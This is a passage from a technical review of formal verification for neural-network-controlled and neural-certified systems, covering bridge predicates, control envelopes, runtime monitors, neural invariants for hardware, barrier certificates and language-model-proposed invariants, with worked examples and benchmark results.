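Changes are harder to notice when the statement passes through several forms. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives the example of a car whose network controls the braking as it approaches another car. The network works with numbers scaled between −1 and 1, while the safety claim is about metres and seconds. Suppose an output of −1 means braking at 5 metres per second squared, and safety requires at least 4. The network must then output −0.8 or less. If someone changes this limit to −0.4, a network that brakes at only 2 metres per second squared can pass. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the safety claim allows the car to start braking from just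 over 50 metres away, but this network needs 100 metres to stop.

Komendantskaya therefore states separate properties for the network, for the same behaviour in real-world units, and for the whole system, and requires a proof of each link between them. The change to −0.4 would break the first link, because the network's property would no longer imply adequate braking. Someone still has to check the statement about the whole system carefully. In the formula printed for this example, the network chooses the acceleration once, and the car then follows the equations of motion. A proof of that formula wouldn't by itself cover a car that makes a new decision many times a second.

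The remedy is to put the statement and its definitions where the generator can't change them. The designer fixes the initial states, the update rule, the permitted inputs and the safety condition before the search begins. The generator may submit a candidate and, if necessary, a proof. The checker builds the obligations from the designer's files, rejects any proof with missing steps, and lists every assumption the proof uses. It should also record exactly which network file it checked, so nobody can deploy a different one.

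This doesn't help if the designer's own statement is wrong, but some simple tests can reveal mistakes. A solver can check that at least one initial state and one unsafe state exist, which would have exposed the empty unsafe set in the previous section. The designer can also take a known bad run, such as five inputs of 3 for the toy network, and confirm that it counts as a violation under the statement. This test would catch the higher limit of 16, because the run's output is 15, and also the narrower range of inputs.

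Murray's work is an example of dividing this task between a person and untrusted tools. AI systems helped write its formal proofs, which the proof assistant Rocq checks. Murray reports auditing the definitions, the assumed facts and the main theorem statements, because Rocq can't check whether those express what the author meant. The certifier that produced the experimental results is a separate Python program, and the Rocq proofs don't cover its code.

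## How can an invariant be checked when a neural network controls the system?

When a neural network controls a system, initiation and safety are usually the easy conditions to check, because neither mentions the network. Preservation does mention it, and takes the form

I ∧ Net ∧ Env ⇒ I′

Here I is the candidate invariant, Net means that the action a is the network's output in state s, and Env relates s and a to the states that may follow. The formula combines a large network with the equations of a physical environment, and few tools can handle both.

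### Why one tool struggles with the whole condition

An SMT solver such as Z3 can express every part of the formula. But each ReLU unit in the network adds a case distinction, and Zhou and Tripakis found that Z3 soon timed out. Network verifiers can handle much larger networks, but they accept a narrower range of queries.

In Zhou and Tripakis's test system, an object moves across a plane, and each step changes its horizontal position from x to x + 0.1a, where x is an input of the network and a is an output. They report that the network verifiers they considered could not take this sum as part of a specification. They also tried to build the environment into the network as extra layers, but the tools did not support adding a network's input to its output. Random disturbances make the environment even harder to build in, because a network gives one output for each input, while a disturbed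 environment has many possible next states.

### Splitting the condition with a bridge

Zhou and Tripakis separate the network from the environment with a bridge predicate, which is a condition on the state and the action together. It replaces preservation with two smaller conditions:

- Network condition: I ∧ Net ⇒ Bridge.
- Environment condition: Bridge ∧ Env ⇒ I′.

These conditions are enough to prove preservation. If a state satisfies I, the network condition guarantees that the state and the action the network chooses there satisfy the bridge. The environment condition then guarantees that every state that may follow also satisfies I.

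Conversely, if preservation holds, a bridge exists, namely I ∧ Net. But this bridge puts the whole network back into the environment condition, so a useful bridge has to be simpler.

A bridge can also be too simple, as the modulo-4 counter shows. The counter resets to 0 if a ≥ 0 and otherwise goes up by 1, and the candidate is 0 ≤ s ≤ 3. Suppose the network outputs −1 when s is 0, 1 or 2, and 1 when s is 3. The candidate is then inductive. The strongest bridge that mentions only the action is "a is −1 or 1", since the network produces both values. The environment condition must then hold for s = 3 and a = −1, but it fails there because the counter goes to 4. The network never outputs −1 at s = 3, but the bridge doesn't exclude that case. Adding the candidate to the bridge doesn't help, because s = 3 satisfies the candidate.

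A bridge over both state and action preserves the connection between them. It requires that either s is 0, 1 or 2 and a = −1, or s = 3 and a = 1. The next state is 1, 2 or 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the environment condition holds.

### How the algorithm builds a bridge

The algorithm starts with the whole candidate invariant as a single region and processes each region p as follows:

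1. **Bound.** A network verifier computes limits on the outputs that the network can produce anywhere in p.
2. **Accept.** An SMT solver tests whether every state in p, combined with every action within those limits, leads back into I. If so, the algorithm adds the region and its limits to the bridge.
3. **Refute.** If not, the solver tests whether all these combinations lead outside I. If they do, the candidate is not inductive, and the algorithm stops.
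4. **Split.** Otherwise, the algorithm divides p into smaller regions and processes each of them.

If no regions remain, the candidate is inductive. For the counter, the algorithm begins with 0 ≤ s ≤ 3, where the network's output lies between −1 and 1. The combination s = 3, a = −1 leads outside this range, but others stay inside, so the algorithm splits the region into {0, 1} and {2, 3}. On {0, 1} the output is always −1 and the next state is 1 or 2, so it accepts. It has to split {2, 3} again, and then accepts both {2}, which leads to 3, and {3}, which leads to 0. If the network had output −1 at s = 3, the region {3} would have led only to 4, and the algorithm would have rejected the candidate.

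The refutation test has to be strict because the output limits may include actions that the network never takes, so one bad combination does not refute the invariant. In an environment with disturbances, the test is stricter than necessary because it requires a region where every next state is bad, even though a single bad next state is enough to break preservation.

Splitting may also go on forever, even when the candidate is inductive. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, the network outputs a = 1 − x, and the next state is x + a. The next state is always 1, so the candidate 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 is inductive. But on a region from l to u, the output limits allow a = 1 − l even when x = u, so the solver must allow for a next state of 1 + (u − l), which exceeds 1 however narrow the region is. If the network output a = 0.9 − x instead, regions of width 1/16 would be narrow enough, and the algorithm would finish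 with 16 of them.

### Results on a steering problem

In the experiments, the network steers the object towards a target. The object starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7, and must keep x between 0.22 and 0.98 and y between 0.54 and 0.98. The candidate invariant is a rectangle slightly smaller than this safe region, with x from 0.25 to 0.95 and y from 0.55 to 0.95. The object moves exactly as commanded in one version of the environment, while in the noisy version an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1 scales each movement.

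Zhou and Tripakis trained networks of nine sizes for each version, from two layers of 32 units to two layers of 1,024, and compared the bridge method with a single Z3 query. These are some of the running times in seconds, with a limit of one hour:

| Network | Exact: one formula | Exact: bridge | Noisy: one formula | Noisy: bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 51.59 | 0.73 | 39.73 | 0.83 |
| 2 × 56 | 1,203.76 | 0.42 | timeout | 0.46 |
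| 2 × 128 | timeout | 2.21 | timeout | 1.43 |
| 2 × 1,024 | timeout | 1.94 | timeout | 5.23 |

The single-formula method timed out on every network larger than 2 × 56. The bridge method settled all 18 cases, proving the candidate inductive in 17 and refuting it for the exact version with the 2 × 128 network. Judging from the query counts, the bridge method examined 160 regions in the refuted case, of which it accepted 95, split 64 and refuted one.

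The refutation rules out the candidate but doesn't show that the controller is unsafe. NNV, a tool that follows the reachable states forward for a limited time, proved the same controller safe for 50 steps. But NNV failed on the 2 × 40 and 2 × 512 networks, although the invariant shows both are safe indefinitely. Zhou and Tripakis attribute such failures to approximation errors and call their own method exact by comparison. Their method's output limits are also approximations, but the algorithm can tighten them by splitting, and their errors don't accumulate from one step to the next.

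The test problem has only two state variables. Each split halves a region along every dimension, which gives four pieces here but would give 64 with six variables. Zhou and Tripakis note that the SMT queries for different regions can run in parallel because the queries are independent. The method also needs someone to supply the candidate invariant, and they leave the automatic search for one to future work.

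### What the bridge adds to the trusted base

The bridge, like the invariant, is only proposed, and a false bridge can be as harmful as a false invariant. Suppose the counter's network outputs −1 at s = 3, but the bridge gives a = 1 there. The environment condition still holds even though the real counter moves to 4, so only the network condition can expose the mistake.

The algorithm's bridge satisfies the network condition by construction, so the algorithm never checks that condition in a separate query. The regions cover I, so every state in I lies in one of them. The limits for that region contain the network's output, so the state and action satisfy the bridge.

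This argument depends on the output limits being correct. Zhou and Tripakis compute them with AutoLIRPA, the core of a widely used network verifier, and their soundness theorem assumes its results are correct. If a rounding error like those described in the previous section produced false limits, the algorithm could certify a false invariant. The SMT solver would not detect the error because it does not receive the network as input.

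Each region and its limits make an ordinary single-pass query, so someone could save the finished bridge and check it independently by sending these queries to a different verifier. The largest network in the noisy environment would require 307 queries.

### Starting from a proved control rule

Another approach sets the condition on states and actions before anyone trains a network. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from a control envelope, a rule for which actions are allowed in each state. The envelope usually allows several actions, so a network can learn to choose among them for comfort or efficiency.

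The first step is to use differential dynamic logic to prove that the envelope is safe. This logic is for programs that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion described by differential equations. The proof uses an inductive invariant and covers the motion between decisions, whereas the bridge method treats time as a sequence of steps. KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for this logic, checks the proof.

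For example, suppose a robot is at distance p from a wall and chooses a speed v towards it at least once every T seconds. The envelope allows any v ≥ 0 for which p − Tv ≥ 0, and the invariant is p ≥ 0. The robot travels at most Tv before its next decision, so it can't pass the wall.

A method called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a controller monitor, a formula that is true only for actions that the envelope allows. For the robot, the monitor is v ≥ 0 and p − Tv ≥ 0. A network verifier then searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but where the network's action violates the monitor. If there is none, the envelope allows every run of the network-controlled robot, so the safety proof also covers those runs. Teuber and colleagues call this approach VerSAILLE.

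The monitor therefore does the same job as a bridge, but it comes from the environment and the safety proof instead of the network's outputs, so one proof can serve many networks. However, somebody has to find a suitable envelope, and the check may reject a network for harmless actions that the envelope forbids.

The monitor's formulas often contain products of variables and many alternative cases, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a standard form. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which replaces nonlinear terms with linear bounds and sends linear queries to an existing verifier. A counterexample to a linear query may be a false alarm caused by the approximation, so Mosaic checks the region around it where the same ReLU units are active. The network is a linear function in that region, so Mosaic can substitute that function into the original formula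 and use an SMT solver to determine exactly whether the region contains a real counterexample.

The main test used networks that advise pilots on climbing or descending to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 270 ReLU units and is used after one particular previous advisory. An existing proof in differential dynamic logic supplied the envelope and the invariant. With the other aircraft assumed to fly level and "clear of conflict" advisories ignored, the method proved two of the eight networks safe in about 20 minutes each. It found the other six unsafe and listed all the regions of counterexamples, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network. In one case, a network reversed earlier advice to climb, and a near collision followed six seconds later. A less complete search with the other aircraft climbing or descending found counterexamples even for the two networks proved safe for level flight.

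Good average performance can hide such failures. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. The network did well in trials, but the verifier showed that unlikely gusts could make it fail in large parts of its operating range. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the approach to highway driving.

### Allowing for errors in sensing, arithmetic and braking

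VerSAILLE assumes that sensors, arithmetic and motors are exact. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows that a control rule can be safe under this assumption but impossible to follow safely in practice. The robot's envelope is an example. Suppose the robot's actual speed can exceed the commanded speed by a small amount δ. Even if the commanded speed is always 0, the robot may move forward by Tδ in each cycle and eventually hit the wall. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because the envelope doesn't allow the robot to reverse.

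The researchers therefore first test whether the envelope itself is robust. They describe this as a game in which one player chooses allowed actions and an opponent adds errors within fixed limits. The envelope is robust if the first player can always keep the system safe. If the robot may reverse and δ is small enough, it can choose a speed v with p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, so the envelope is robust.

A robust envelope only guarantees that a safe action exists, so the verifier must still check that the network chooses one. The resulting action must satisfy the monitor for every state in the invariant and every permitted error in the sensors or the output. In the robot example, the formula v = 9.5 − 100/(q + 10) stands in for the network, where q is the measured distance and T is 1. If the measured distance and the speed can each be wrong by up to 0.25, the true distance is at least q − 0.25 and the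 true speed is at most 9.75 − 100/(q + 10). After one cycle, the remaining distance is at least q − 10 + 100/(q + 10), which equals q²/(q + 10). This is never negative, so the robot doesn't hit the wall.

A tool called Daisy then writes fixed-point code, which stores numbers with a limited number of digits, and proves that the code's rounding error stays within the permitted limit. Because the robot tolerates an error of 0.25, Daisy could use 17 or fewer bits per number instead of 32, which reduced the computation from 68 machine cycles to 30.

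The same analysis exposed a flaw in the earlier work on cruise control. The envelope in the 2024 paper included situations where only braking at exactly the maximum rate would avoid a crash, so slightly weaker braking could cause one. The researchers revised the envelope and proved it safe again. They then verified a network with 256 ReLU units, allowing errors of up to 1.0 in the acceleration. This took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes under exact arithmetic. The increase was proportionally smaller for the two aircraft networks that had passed earlier, from 19 to 27 minutes and from 16 to 19. The paper concludes that allowing for errors adds no significant overhead, which understates the increase for the cruise-control network.

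These proofs cover rounding in the deployed controller, but they depend on the verifier's own arithmetic. The tool that checks the networks uses nnenum, one of the verifiers that the backdoor in the previous section caused to give wrong results.

### Joining the two proofs

The proof about the environment and the proof about the network usually come from different programs, and someone has to show that they fit together. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, point out that the 2024 work on differential dynamic logic connected the two proofs on paper. A mismatch in units or variable names could go unnoticed. Their language, Vehicle, lets the user write the network's condition once and export it to both a network verifier and a theorem prover.

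One of their examples is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the car's sideways position changes by the sum of its sideways velocity and the wind speed. A sensor then measures the position with an error of at most 0.25, and the network adds a correction f to the velocity. The network must keep f within 1.25 of x₁ − 2x₀ whenever the new measurement x₀ and the previous measurement x₁ both lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

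Some arithmetic shows why this is enough. Suppose the car was at p₁ one step ago and is now at p₀. Without a correction or a change in the wind, it would move by p₀ − p₁ again and reach 2p₀ − p₁. With perfect measurements, a correction of p₁ − 2p₀ would bring it to 0, the middle of the road. The correction counts the newer measurement twice, so sensor errors can shift the car by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The network's own deviation adds less than 1.25 and the wind at most 1, so the car stays less than 3 units from the middle. The next measurement is therefore between −3.25 and 3.25, and the same argument applies to the next step.

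Daggitt and colleagues proved this result in four theorem provers (Rocq, Isabelle/HOL, Agda and Imandra) for every controller that satisfies the condition. A network verifier must still check whether a particular network satisfies it. They also used Rocq to prove that a medical device with a network controller stays safe indefinitely in a continuous-time model.

### Checking a certificate while the system runs

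All these methods need a proof that covers the whole invariant, and such a proof may be infeasible when the system has many state variables. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) instead check a certificate while the system is running, and only for the states it might enter soon.

One monitor observes the system's current state and computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a fixed time, called the lookahead horizon. This requires a model of the system and limits on the controller's actions, but not the controller's code. A verifier then checks whether the certificate's conditions hold throughout the region. If they don't, the monitor issues a warning and can hand control to a backup system.

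Each check must cover more than the required warning time, because the check itself takes time and its result must remain valid until the next one is ready. Suppose the monitor observes the system every 0.1 seconds and must give 2 seconds' warning. If a check takes up to 0.1 seconds and the next result is ready 0.1 seconds later, each check must cover 2.2 seconds.

If the predicted region contains the system's path, the verifier is correct, and each check finishes on time, a positive result guarantees that the conditions hold along the path up to the chosen horizon. The guarantee doesn't cover later times or other runs. In the earlier example, x rises from 0 by 0.0001 at each step and the false invariant is x ≤ 0.5. With a horizon of 200 steps, the monitor would approve the invariant for about 4,800 steps and then warn that x was about to leave it. A full check would have rejected the invariant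 before the system started.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another satellite, using certificates that are themselves ReLU networks. A conventional verifier had proved two of these certificates valid, refuted the largest one and failed to settle another within two hours. In 323 runs from random starting states, the monitor did not warn for either valid certificate. For the refuted certificate, it warned in five runs with a horizon of 4 seconds and in 181 with a horizon of 20 seconds. It also warned for the unsettled certificate. Each check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the satellite's control interval of 100 milliseconds.

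The short horizon missed so much partly because this version of the monitor, as printed, examines the certificate only if the predicted region includes an unsafe state. Otherwise it lets the system continue. That is reasonable for safety, because no unsafe state is within reach, but a positive result then doesn't show that the certificate is valid, even locally. This is weaker than the guarantee in the paper's general theorem.

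A warning doesn't prove that the system was about to fail, since the predicted region may include states the system would never have reached. The warning may also come too late for the backup to react if the system is already close to the edge of the certified region, as Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge.

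## What changes when the invariant is itself a neural network?

In the steering and aircraft examples, the network was part of the system and the invariant was an ordinary formula, but a network can also be the invariant. It takes a state s and outputs a score V(s), and the candidate invariant is the set of states whose score is at most some threshold κ. For example, ReLU(m) + ReLU(−m) is the distance of m from 0, so with κ = 2 this two-unit network represents "m lies between −2 and 2". Larger networks can represent irregular regions that a template of straight lines cannot.

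The checker must analyze the certificate network, V, as well as the system. Take the memory unit from an earlier section, which replaces m with m/2 + x for some x between −1 and 1. Preservation fails if some m and x satisfy V(m) ≤ 2 and V(m/2 + x) > 2. The query for such values contains V twice, once for the memory value before the step and once for the value after, so V's two ReLU units become four. If another network controls the system, the query must include that network too.

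### The learn-and-check loop

Researchers usually train such a network with a learn-and-check loop:

1. Collect some sample states and steps of the system.
2. Choose weights and a threshold for which the conditions hold on every sample.
3. Search the whole state space for a violation.
4. If the search finds one, add it to the samples and return to step 2. If the checker proves that there is none, accept the candidate.

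A network trained on samples can still violate the conditions between them, so the proof comes entirely from the check in step 3. When the loop accepts V and κ, the checker has reported that no initial state scores above κ, that no step leads from a score of at most κ to one above it, and that every bad state scores above κ. If the checker is sound, these conditions hold, and the set of states with V(s) ≤ κ is an inductive invariant that excludes the bad states. The system is therefore safe, however the learner found the weights.

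Soundness holds only if the checker examines the final network. If someone rounds the weights after the check, the proof applies to a different function. A timeout must also count as a rejection.

The loop between learner and checker may never end, even if a valid invariant exists. Suppose x starts at 0, each step replaces x with x/2 + 1, and values of 3 or more are unsafe. The condition x ≤ 2.5 is an invariant because a step from 2.5 leads to 2.25 and smaller values lead to smaller results. But if the learner always proposes the lowest threshold that fits its samples, it starts with x ≤ 0, and the checker returns the step from 0 to 1. The learner then proposes x ≤ 1, receives the step from 1 to 1.5, proposes x ≤ 1.5, and so on. The thresholds approach 2 but never reach it.

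The loop must end if the weights can take only finitely many values and the learner always satisfies every sample, because each counterexample rules out at least the current candidate. However, there may be far too many candidates to try.

If the loop runs out of time or the training gets stuck, we can't conclude anything about the system. A learner that solves the constraints exactly can sometimes show that no weights satisfy all the samples. A valid certificate would satisfy them, so none exists for that size of network and range of weights, though a larger network might still work. The counterexamples don't show that the system is unsafe either, because each is a single step that may start in an unreachable state.

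### One network for safety and progress

*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) uses this loop to verify digital hardware, with a neural network as the proof. The circuits themselves contain no neural networks.

Besides safety properties, the method covers liveness properties, which require that a good event eventually happens. An invariant alone can't prove liveness, because a system can stay in a safe region without the good event ever happening. The usual proof uses a ranking function, a quantity that must keep decreasing until the good event happens but can't decrease forever.

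The example circuit has a six-bit counter c, which starts at 0, rises by 1 at each clock tick, and returns to 0 after 63. Signal a is on while c is below 60, and signal b is on only when c is 60. The property is that b eventually comes on and that a stays on until then.

A small automaton runs alongside the circuit and detects violations. It starts in the state "waiting" and stays there while a is on and b is off. If b comes on, it moves permanently to "done". If both signals are off, it moves permanently to "failed". "Waiting" and "failed" are marked states, and a run violates the property exactly when the automaton visits marked states infinitely often. Standard tools can build such an automaton for any property in linear temporal logic, a common language for statements about what happens over time.

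The network gives a score V(s, q) to each combination of a circuit state s and an automaton state q. It must meet two conditions:

- **Start:** if s and q are both initial, then V(s, q) ≤ κ.
- **Step:** if V(s, q) ≤ κ and (s′, q′) may come next, then V(s′, q′) ≤ V(s, q). If q is marked, the score must fall by at least 1.

The start condition is initiation. The step condition implies preservation, because a score that starts at or below κ and never rises stays there. The step condition also proves progress. With integer scores and finitely many states, the score has a lowest possible value and can fall only finitely often. No run can then visit marked states infinitely often, so no run violates the property.

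The step condition already covers safety, so there is no separate safety condition. If the invariant included a "failed" state, the automaton would stay in "failed" and the score would have to fall forever.

For the counter, these scores meet both conditions with κ = 61:

| Automaton state | Counter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 to 60 | 61 − c |
| Waiting | 61 to 63 | 62 |
| Done | any | 0 |
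| Failed | any | 62 |

The run starts with a score of 61, and the score falls by 1 at each tick until it reaches 1 at c = 60. Signal b is then on, so the automaton moves to "done" and the score drops to 0 and stays there. The combinations that score 62 are outside the invariant, so the step condition doesn't apply to them.

The score for "waiting" can't be a single linear function of c. It has to fall at every tick from 0 to 60, so a linear function would be even lower at 61 and would put that state inside the invariant. Both signals are off at 61, so the automaton would move to "failed", where no score can keep falling. No run reaches c = 61 while the automaton is waiting, but the condition applies to every state in the invariant. The network therefore needs at least one unit that switches between 60 and 61.

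The example also shows why the method needs an invariant. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier version that learned only a ranking function, whose score had to fall at every marked state, including unreachable ones. No such function exists for this circuit, because the unreachable "failed" states repeat forever.

### Checking and training the network

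The checker runs two queries. The first looks for an initial combination that scores above κ, and the second looks for a single step that starts at or below κ and breaks the step condition. If both return UNSAT, the proof is complete for runs of any length. The program runs the second query separately for each pair of automaton states, so one round can return several counterexamples.

For the learner, Giacobbe and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a mixed-integer linear program that solves for the network's weights. The first layer is linear in the unknown weights because it multiplies them by known samples. Later layers normally multiply unknown weights by unknown values, which makes the problem nonlinear. They avoid this by using units that output only 1 or −1. Multiplying a weight w by such an output gives either w or −w, and the solver can represent that choice with a binary variable.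 These units switch a set of linear functions on or off, and the score is the sum of those that are on.

The learner starts with one linear function for each automaton state. If no weights fit the samples, it adds a hidden unit and tries again, up to a fixed limit. The learner solved 48 per cent of the evaluation tasks with linear functions alone and 87 per cent when it could add units. The sample set starts empty and gains only counterexamples, since adding random samples at the start made almost no difference.

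### Results on 634 hardware tasks

The evaluation used 11 textbook-level designs, such as display controllers, a serial transmitter and various counters. By varying their sizes and properties, the researchers obtained 634 tasks and allowed each tool five hours per task. They compared their method with three established hardware verifiers and, on liveness, with their 2024 version. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

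| Property | Tasks | 2025 method | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC | 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 | not applicable |
| Liveness only | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 | 172 |
| Both | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 | not applicable |

On pure safety tasks, where a proof needs only an invariant, the neural method roughly matches the best tools but doesn't outperform them. On 80 per cent of these tasks, both it and the fastest established tool finished within a second. But nuXmv and ABC solved every task, while the neural method missed 16, all from one design that controls the timing of a data bus.

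The method does better when the property involves liveness. It was faster than every other tool on 61 per cent of the combined tasks, and at least 100 times as fast on 43 per cent. Its lead in the number of tasks solved is smaller, with 554 across all three types compared with 540 for nuXmv. It failed on all 16 liveness tasks for a load-store design, although the 2024 version had solved 15 of them.

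Many of the failures came from the learner, Gurobi, which is the solver that chose the weights. It failed on 13 per cent of the tasks, nearly always because it crashed, found no weights within the set limits, or returned weights that didn't give the right scores when recomputed. With the SMT solver Z3 as the learner instead, the method solved 96 per cent of the tasks, though Gurobi was on average seven times as fast on those it solved. Such faults can stop the method from finding a proof, but the separate check prevents them from producing a false one.

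### Barrier functions for continuous systems

For a physical system in continuous time, the checker needs the network's slope as well as its value, because the rate at which the score changes depends on the slope and the system's motion. The methods below reverse the earlier sign convention, so the certified region is where the barrier function is zero or more.

*Fossil 2.0* (2023) extends the FOSSIL tool described earlier to more kinds of property, and it can learn a controller together with its certificate. As Abate explains, the proof then applies to the system with that particular controller. An SMT solver checks the conditions over the real numbers, including all the nonlinear functions in the network and the equations of motion. (The next section discusses a recheck of some of FOSSIL's certificates.)

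This kind of check becomes slow as networks grow. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) tested FOSSIL's approach with the solver dReal. For networks with two layers of 64 units, dReal took 635 seconds on one system and 1,820 on another, and timed out on a third. It also timed out on a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units.

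### Exact checks for ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear within each pattern of active units, so the boundary of its certified region consists of flat pieces. A run can leave the region only by crossing one of them. The checker can therefore test each piece to see whether the motion points outwards anywhere on it.

The difficulty is at the corners, where the network has no well-defined slope. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* criticises earlier methods for giving ReLU a slope at 0 and then applying a theorem that requires a smooth function. For example, let B(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, so the region is x ≥ 0. A program that sets ReLU's slope at 0 to zero, as many do, calculates that B has slope zero at the boundary. It then computes a zero rate of change for B there whatever the motion, so it would accept the region even for a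 point that moves left at speed 1 and leaves immediately.

*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) avoids this mistake by treating the corners separately. But if n linear regions meet at a corner, its method may have to check up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of them. The later paper proves that checking each flat piece together with its edges is enough. In the example, the slope on either side of 0 is 1, so motion to the left gives a negative rate and the check rejects the region.

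Under mild assumptions, the region is invariant if and only if every piece passes, so this method can also prove that a certificate is wrong. In tests on 24 certificates, it proved 17 valid and refuted seven. The 2023 method proved five and left the rest unsettled. The cost rises steeply with the number of state variables, as the slowest case for each system shows:

| State variables | Hidden layers | Result | Time (seconds) |
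|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96, 96 | refuted | 774 |
| 3 | 96, 96 | proved | 19,686 |
| 4 | 24, 24 | refuted | 22,571 |
| 6 | 12, 12 | refuted | 31,113 |

These results concern real numbers. If the equations of motion are polynomials, a solver such as Z3 can in principle decide each piece exactly. The experiments used dReal for the nonlinear systems. Its UNSAT answers were proofs, while refutations came from a numerical search for a point where the motion leads outwards.

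The method also has to find every piece of the boundary. It starts from one piece and moves to neighbouring pieces, which is proven to find them all only if the boundary is connected. If the certified region has two separate parts and all the initial states lie in one of them, a search that starts on the boundary of the other part will never check the boundary around the initial states. A trained network can produce such a region, so a sound checker would have to rule this case out or search the boundary of each part separately.

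### Bounds instead of exact checks

Vertovec and colleagues use networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, so there are no flat pieces to list. They replace the exact conditions with easier-to-check linear bounds on the network's value, its slope and the system's equations of motion over a small region.

The rate of change includes the product of the slope and the speed, and the method requires a linear bound on this product. Suppose the slope p is at least 1 and the speed f is at least −1 throughout the region. Then (p − 1)(f + 1) ≥ 0, which rearranges to pf ≥ f − p + 1. The right-hand side contains no product, so linear bounds on p and f give a linear lower bound on the rate.

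The checker accepts a region if the bounds prove the conditions throughout it, and rejects the certificate if they prove that the conditions fail somewhere in it. Otherwise, it cuts the region in two along its longest edge and checks each half. Most cuts occur where the network's value or the invariance condition is close to zero, because even a small error in the bounds matters there.

The certificate in this case is a control barrier function. It proves that at every state in the region, some permitted action keeps the system inside. A controller must still choose such an action. The function's value may decrease while the system is well inside the region, but the maximum allowed rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the boundary.

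On the two systems that dReal solved, the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, more than 300 times as fast as dReal. It verified the network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds. The hardest case was a network with only two layers of 64 units, which took 36 minutes and about three million regions. That network was apparently for balancing a pole on a cart, a system with four state variables, so the number of state variables can matter more than the size of the network.

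The theorem behind this method assumes exact real arithmetic, but the program computes its bounds on a graphics card. The rounding errors described earlier could therefore affect the result unless the program allows for them.

### What integers make easier

Hardware avoids several of these problems because its registers hold integers of a fixed size. The solver can use the same arithmetic as the circuit, without a tolerance or an error bound. The circuit moves in discrete steps, so the checker doesn't need the network's gradient. Progress is also easier to prove, because an integer score with a lower bound can decrease only finitely many times, while a real-valued score can decrease forever, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

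In principle, every true property also has a proof, because a large enough network could store a separate score for every state. Giacobbe and colleagues point out that this is impractical for all but toy cases. Ten 32-bit registers already allow 2³²⁰ combinations of values.

Rounding the certificate doesn't compromise soundness if it happens before the check. The 2024 method trained networks with real-valued weights, then scaled and rounded the weights to integers so that a fast solver for fixed-size integers could check the networks. Rounding could spoil a good candidate, but the checker examined the rounded version. A network that serves only as a proof doesn't need to be deployed, so it can't behave differently in use from the version that was checked. A control barrier function can lose this advantage if a controller uses it while the system runs.

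### Choosing an architecture

The choice of architecture affects how easy a network is to train and to check. Gradient descent works with many architectures, but it may stop at weights that violate some of the samples, and it can't show that no suitable weights exist. If the units output 1 or −1, an exact solver can find weights that satisfy every sample or prove that there are none. Giacobbe and colleagues leave the extension to other architectures as an open problem.

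For continuous systems, Vertovec and colleagues chose tanh because it consistently gave the largest certified regions in their experiments, and a larger region covers more starting states. With tanh, however, the checker has to rely on bounds and may need millions of regions. ReLU networks allow an exact check, but a larger network can divide the boundary into many more pieces.

Training can also aim to make the network easier to verify. *SEEV* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the training objective that favours networks with fewer linear regions along the safety boundary, so the checker has fewer regions to examine. In the paper's simulations, this made verification significantly more efficient without making the barrier functions worse.

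## How well does checking work when a language model proposes the certificate?

A language model can suggest an invariant after reading a program's code or a system's equations, much as a human expert would. Its suggestions may be false, like those of any other generator, so they need the same checks. Researchers first worked out rules for checking a model's suggestions in ordinary program verification, and later applied the approach to barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions.

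### Proposals as assumptions

*Lemur* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2023) gives rules for combining a language model with a conventional program verifier. Any property the model proposes remains an assumption until the verifier proves it.

Their example is a program that starts x at 0 and repeatedly adds 4. The goal is to prove that x never equals 30. This looks easy, but 19 of the 24 tools in a software verification competition failed on a similar task. A model might first propose "x is even", which is true but doesn't help, because 30 is even too. If it then proposes "x is divisible by 4", the verifier can finish the proof. The condition excludes 30, and adding 4 preserves it. (The paper's own explanation, that x is never divisible by 3, is wrong, because x reaches 12.)

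Suppose instead that the model proposes "x leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4". If the verifier assumes this, it ignores any run from the point where the assumption fails. Since x starts at 0, the assumption fails immediately and the goal holds trivially, as it did with the candidate "false" for the recurrent network. But Lemur's rules make the proposal the next goal to prove. The verifier refutes it, and the model has to repair or replace it.

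A refuted proposal can still help to split a proof into two cases, one where it holds and one where it doesn't. If the program contains a loop, however, this split can make a false goal appear proved. For example, say x starts at 0, each round adds 1, and the goal is that x never exceeds 1. The proposal is "x = 0 at the start of the round". If the verifier assumes the proposal, the run ends after one round, when x is 1. If it assumes the opposite, the run ends immediately. The goal holds in both cases, but the real program takes x to 2 in the second round. Wu and colleagues therefore allow the split only if, within any single run, the proposal is either always true or always false at that line.

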